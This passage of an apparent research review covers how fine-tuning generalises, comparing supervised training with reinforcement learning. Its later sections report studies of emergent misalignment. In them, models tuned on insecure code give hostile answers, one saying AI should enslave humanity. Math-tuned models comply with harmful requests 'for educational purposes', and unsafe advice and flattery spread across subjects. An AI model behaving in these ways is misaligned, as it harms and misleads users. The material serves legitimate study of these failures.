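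Lin and colleagues then gave the model a prompt with the new commands but scored its answers by the old ones, and it solved 93% of the puzzles. The model could still play but was ignoring the part of the prompt that never changed during training. To prevent this, they replaced the four commands with random words in each training example, so that the model could not answer correctly without using the prompt. They also tried training on worked solutions instead of answers alone.

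| Training of Qwen2.5 7B | Sokoban: old commands | Sokoban: new commands | Sokoban: hardest puzzles | Cards: old rule | Cards: 11, 12, 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0.98 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| Answers only, varied prompts | 0.91 | 0.84–0.92 | 0.09 | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Worked solutions | 1.00 | 0.22–0.80 | 0.28 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Worked solutions, varied prompts | 1.00 | 0.97–1.00 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
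| Reinforcement learning | 0.90 | 0.55–0.76 | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.80 |

*Success rates.*

Varied prompts almost completely fixed the problem with renamed commands. They did not help with the rule change that Chu and colleagues had used in the card game, which counted the face cards as 11, 12 and 13. Success there stayed at 0.07. The varied training rules never gave a card a value above 10, so the model faced new numbers as well as a new rule. When the face cards counted as 5 or 7, varied prompts raised success from about 0.24 to 0.70. Only worked solutions helped with the larger numbers, presumably because they taught the model a procedure that works for any number.

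The comparison with reinforcement learning is less convincing. The worked solutions came from a model that had been trained with reinforcement learning on the same game, and the team chose each method's best checkpoint by its test results. A Llama model trained with reinforcement learning solved only 43% of the ordinary Sokoban puzzles, which suggests that the training had gone badly. The study also covers only two games.

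Other apparent failures can result from too little training. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained models on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked solutions and tested them on other subjects. After one pass over the data, the gains outside mathematics were small and some scores had fallen, as earlier studies had reported. The team kept training for eight passes, and most of the scores that had fallen ended above their starting level.

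Repeating problems helped more than adding new ones in this experiment. With the number of training steps held equal, eight passes over 2,500 problems led to a score of 59.9% on a set of hard science questions, compared with 46.8% for one pass over 20,000 problems.

The kind of training data made a large difference too:

| Training data for Qwen3 14B | Science questions | Programming | Following instructions |
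|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 37.5% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, long solutions | 63.3% | 55.1% | 68.9% |
| Mathematics, short summaries of the same solutions | 48.3% | 40.3% | 71.7% |
| A simple number game, long solutions | 53.0% | 43.8% | 61.3% |
| Mathematics, lower-quality solutions | 38.4% | 20.4% | 52.8% |

Fine-tuning on long solutions to a simple number game improved performance in science and programming more than fine-tuning on short solutions to varied mathematics problems. Ren and colleagues think the models learned habits from the long solutions, such as checking a result and going back after a mistake, and applied them to the other tasks. Weaker models improved little or got worse, and seemed to copy the length of the solutions without learning the habits.

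Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, studied the effect of the amount of training data. In a typical comparison, reinforcement learning generates eight attempts at each problem, while supervised training uses one solution. They trained a 7-billion-weight model on mathematics and tested it on 12 other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised training scored lower with one solution per problem, but came close with about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as the reinforcement learning run had produced. With about 138,000 solutions, including wrong ones, it matched reinforcement learning, and a mixture of solutions from two models did slightly better.

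Output format may explain part of this gap. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with up to ten options per question, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 45.7%, while the model given supervised training on another model's solutions scored 1.1%. Random guessing would score about 10%, so the second model was probably giving its answers in a form that the scoring program couldn't read. A model that can't present its answers properly after a change of task is still failing, but this is much easier to fix than a lack of understanding.

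Current evidence suggests that the gap between supervised training and reinforcement learning comes mainly from the data and the length of training, rather than from the supervised method itself. However, the best supervised data in both Lin's and Hou's studies came mostly or entirely from models that had already gone through reinforcement learning. Supervised training can match reinforcement learning when such data is available, but reinforcement learning produces the data during training and also tends to preserve older abilities better.

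The bank's answers are one or two words long, so the most relevant result is the one for varied prompts with bare answers. If the list of topics and the instructions are identical in every training example, the model can learn to ignore them, and will then ignore a new topic or a changed definition too. Masking category names in GoLLIE, which seems like a similar remedy, made almost no difference, probably because GoLLIE's prompts already varied between datasets and the names in its tests kept their ordinary meanings.

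### When narrow training has broad effects

Besides the useful transfer that all of these studies look for, Ren and colleagues found a harmful kind. After training on long mathematics solutions, their models complied with harmful requests more often, in many cases after reasoning that the request was "for educational purposes". Safety fell much less when the training solutions left out the reasoning.

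Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe emergent misalignment in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models to write code with security holes, using examples that contained no opinions or advice. According to Nature Asia, the tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code. In one such answer, it said that AI should enslave humanity. The original model gave no harmful or hostile answers to these questions.

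The 20% figure comes from eight questions that the team selected. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that the rate was 6% on a broader set of 48 questions fixed in advance. That is still a lot for a model fine-tuned only on programming data.

In one control, the team presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. If the model had learned only how to write insecure code, the stated purpose of the code shouldn't have mattered. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that training on secure code didn't cause the broad misalignment either.

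This result counts against the view that narrow training has only narrow effects. It fits the idea, from the section on pretraining, that fine-tuning selects among rules that were already plausible under the pretrained model. "Write insecure code" and "act against the user" both fit the training examples, so the model's behavior on other tasks depends on how plausible each rule was before fine-tuning. When a teacher requests the same code, "act against the user" is a poor explanation for it.

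There is some direct evidence that the relevant pattern exists before fine-tuning. The study of the persona subspace found a small set of directions in the original model's internal activations shared by four unrelated kinds of bad training data. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. The study also found that spreading a fixed number of bad examples over more subjects made the misalignment worse. This is similar to Jung and colleagues' finding that many labels with few pictures each transferred better than few labels with many, except that here the transfer was harmful.

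Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Other researchers had reported that a little good data quickly reverses the misalignment, but most of this apparent recovery disappeared when Rao and colleagues controlled for the length of the answers. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), it is still an open question why the misalignment generalises so broadly.

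### How far can anyone predict the spread?

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models of 7 to 14 billion weights on answers that showed one trait (unsafe advice or excessive flattery) in one subject, such as medicine. They then measured how often the trait appeared in that subject and in others, such as cooking or home repairs, and found a surprisingly regular pattern.

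If *p*<sub>trained</sub> is the rate in the trained subject and *p*<sub>new</sub> the rate in a new one, the two approximately satisfy

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{new}}) = \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, turning 50% into 0 and 84% into 1. With invented values of −0.5 for α and 0.8 for β, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 84% of the time would give unsafe home-repair advice 62% of the time. If lighter training reduced the medical rate to 50%, the home-repair rate would fall to 31%.

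For each pair of subjects, models of different sizes and from different companies fell close to the same line, which explained at least 90% of the variation in all 14 pairs in the main comparison. In a stricter test, the line was fitted to four models and used to predict the fifth. It typically explained 94% of the variation for flattery but only 67% for unsafe advice. One model had a much flatter line than the rest in some pairs.

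When changes to the learning rate, the length of training or the LoRA settings reduced the spread of a trait, they did so mainly by making the model learn less of it. LoRA may therefore protect old knowledge without stopping a new behaviour from spreading.

The choice of layers mattered more. For unsafe advice, updating only the last three layers gave a lower slope than updating only the first three in all ten pairs. For medicine and home repairs, the slope was 0.37 with the last three layers and 0.63 with the first three. Once a model had learned the trait well, training only the later layers led to less unsafe advice in other subjects for the same rate of unsafe medical advice. Flattery spread almost completely whichever layers the team trained. If accuracy spread to new categories the way unsafe advice did, the bank would want to train the early layers, but nobody seems to have tested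 this.

The line predicts how much of a known trait will spread between two subjects already measured with other models, but not which trait a new dataset will bring out. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) came a little closer to predicting that. They used a model's internal activations on particular questions before fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answers to those questions would be afterward.

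Even the direction of the change can depend on when pretraining stopped. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-Training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied many checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo 3. In one test, they gave the model a series of sums whose answers ran 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a sum whose answer broke the sequence. The 32-billion-parameter model got 81% right after 2.17 trillion tokens, none after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion. Its accuracy on ordinary benchmarks barely changed during pretraining.

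When Wen and colleagues fine-tuned different checkpoints on the same insecure code, some became more misaligned and others slightly safer. They also picked one checkpoint that did well on their tests and a later one that did badly. After the same training in mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on science questions and the later one 29.8%. After general training, the earlier checkpoint scored 53% and the later one 21% on robustness to attacks that write the beginning of a harmful answer for the model.

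So two models with equal benchmark scores can generalise differently from the same examples. This is a problem for nearly every result on unseen categories, because researchers usually fine-tune only a model's final checkpoint. Testing several fine-tuning seeds doesn't help, since every run starts from that same checkpoint. Larger models did better on these tests more often, but they showed the same sudden changes on harder tests.

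In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a model in which the cause of a generalization failure is known. They first taught a small model to imitate two characters, using otherwise identical questions marked A or B. "Alice" answers questions marked A and refuses those marked B, and "Bob" does the reverse. The model played each character about half the time and got 40% of the questions right under either mark.

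The model was then trained with reinforcement learning on questions marked A, with a reward for correct answers. Its accuracy rose to 63% on A and fell to zero on B. It had learned to answer as Alice all the time. It could still answer the questions marked B, since they were the same as those marked A.

The mathematics of a simplified version is short. Suppose the model plays character *i* with probability *w<sub>i</sub>*, which it computes from a score η<sub>*i*</sub> in the same way that a classifier turns logits into probabilities. If *r<sub>i</sub>* is that character's average reward on the training tasks and *r̄* the average over all characters, training changes the scores at the rate

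$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

Suppose Alice and Bob are equally probable. If Alice gets 60% of the A questions right and Bob gets none, the average is 0.3, so Alice's score rises at a rate of 0.15 and Bob's falls at the same rate. The equation doesn't include rewards on B questions, so training doesn't penalize a character for failing them. When two characters do equally well on the training tasks, the one that was more probable at the start gains faster, even if it is much worse at everything else.

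The same thing happened with 20 characters and six marks. Training on three marks raised accuracy on those to about 60% and lowered it to zero on the other three. In another version, the marks were years. Training on questions marked 2025 and then on questions marked 2026 raised accuracy on each year in turn, but accuracy on 2027 stayed at zero. Regularly retraining the model on recent examples would therefore not have revealed the problem in advance.

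These experiments also show that reinforcement learning doesn't always generalise, even to identical questions. But Barzdukas and colleagues planted all the characters beforehand, mostly in a model with a billion weights, and gave each set of questions an obvious marker. They present the result as proof that such failures are possible, and it doesn't show how often they happen in models not prepared this way.
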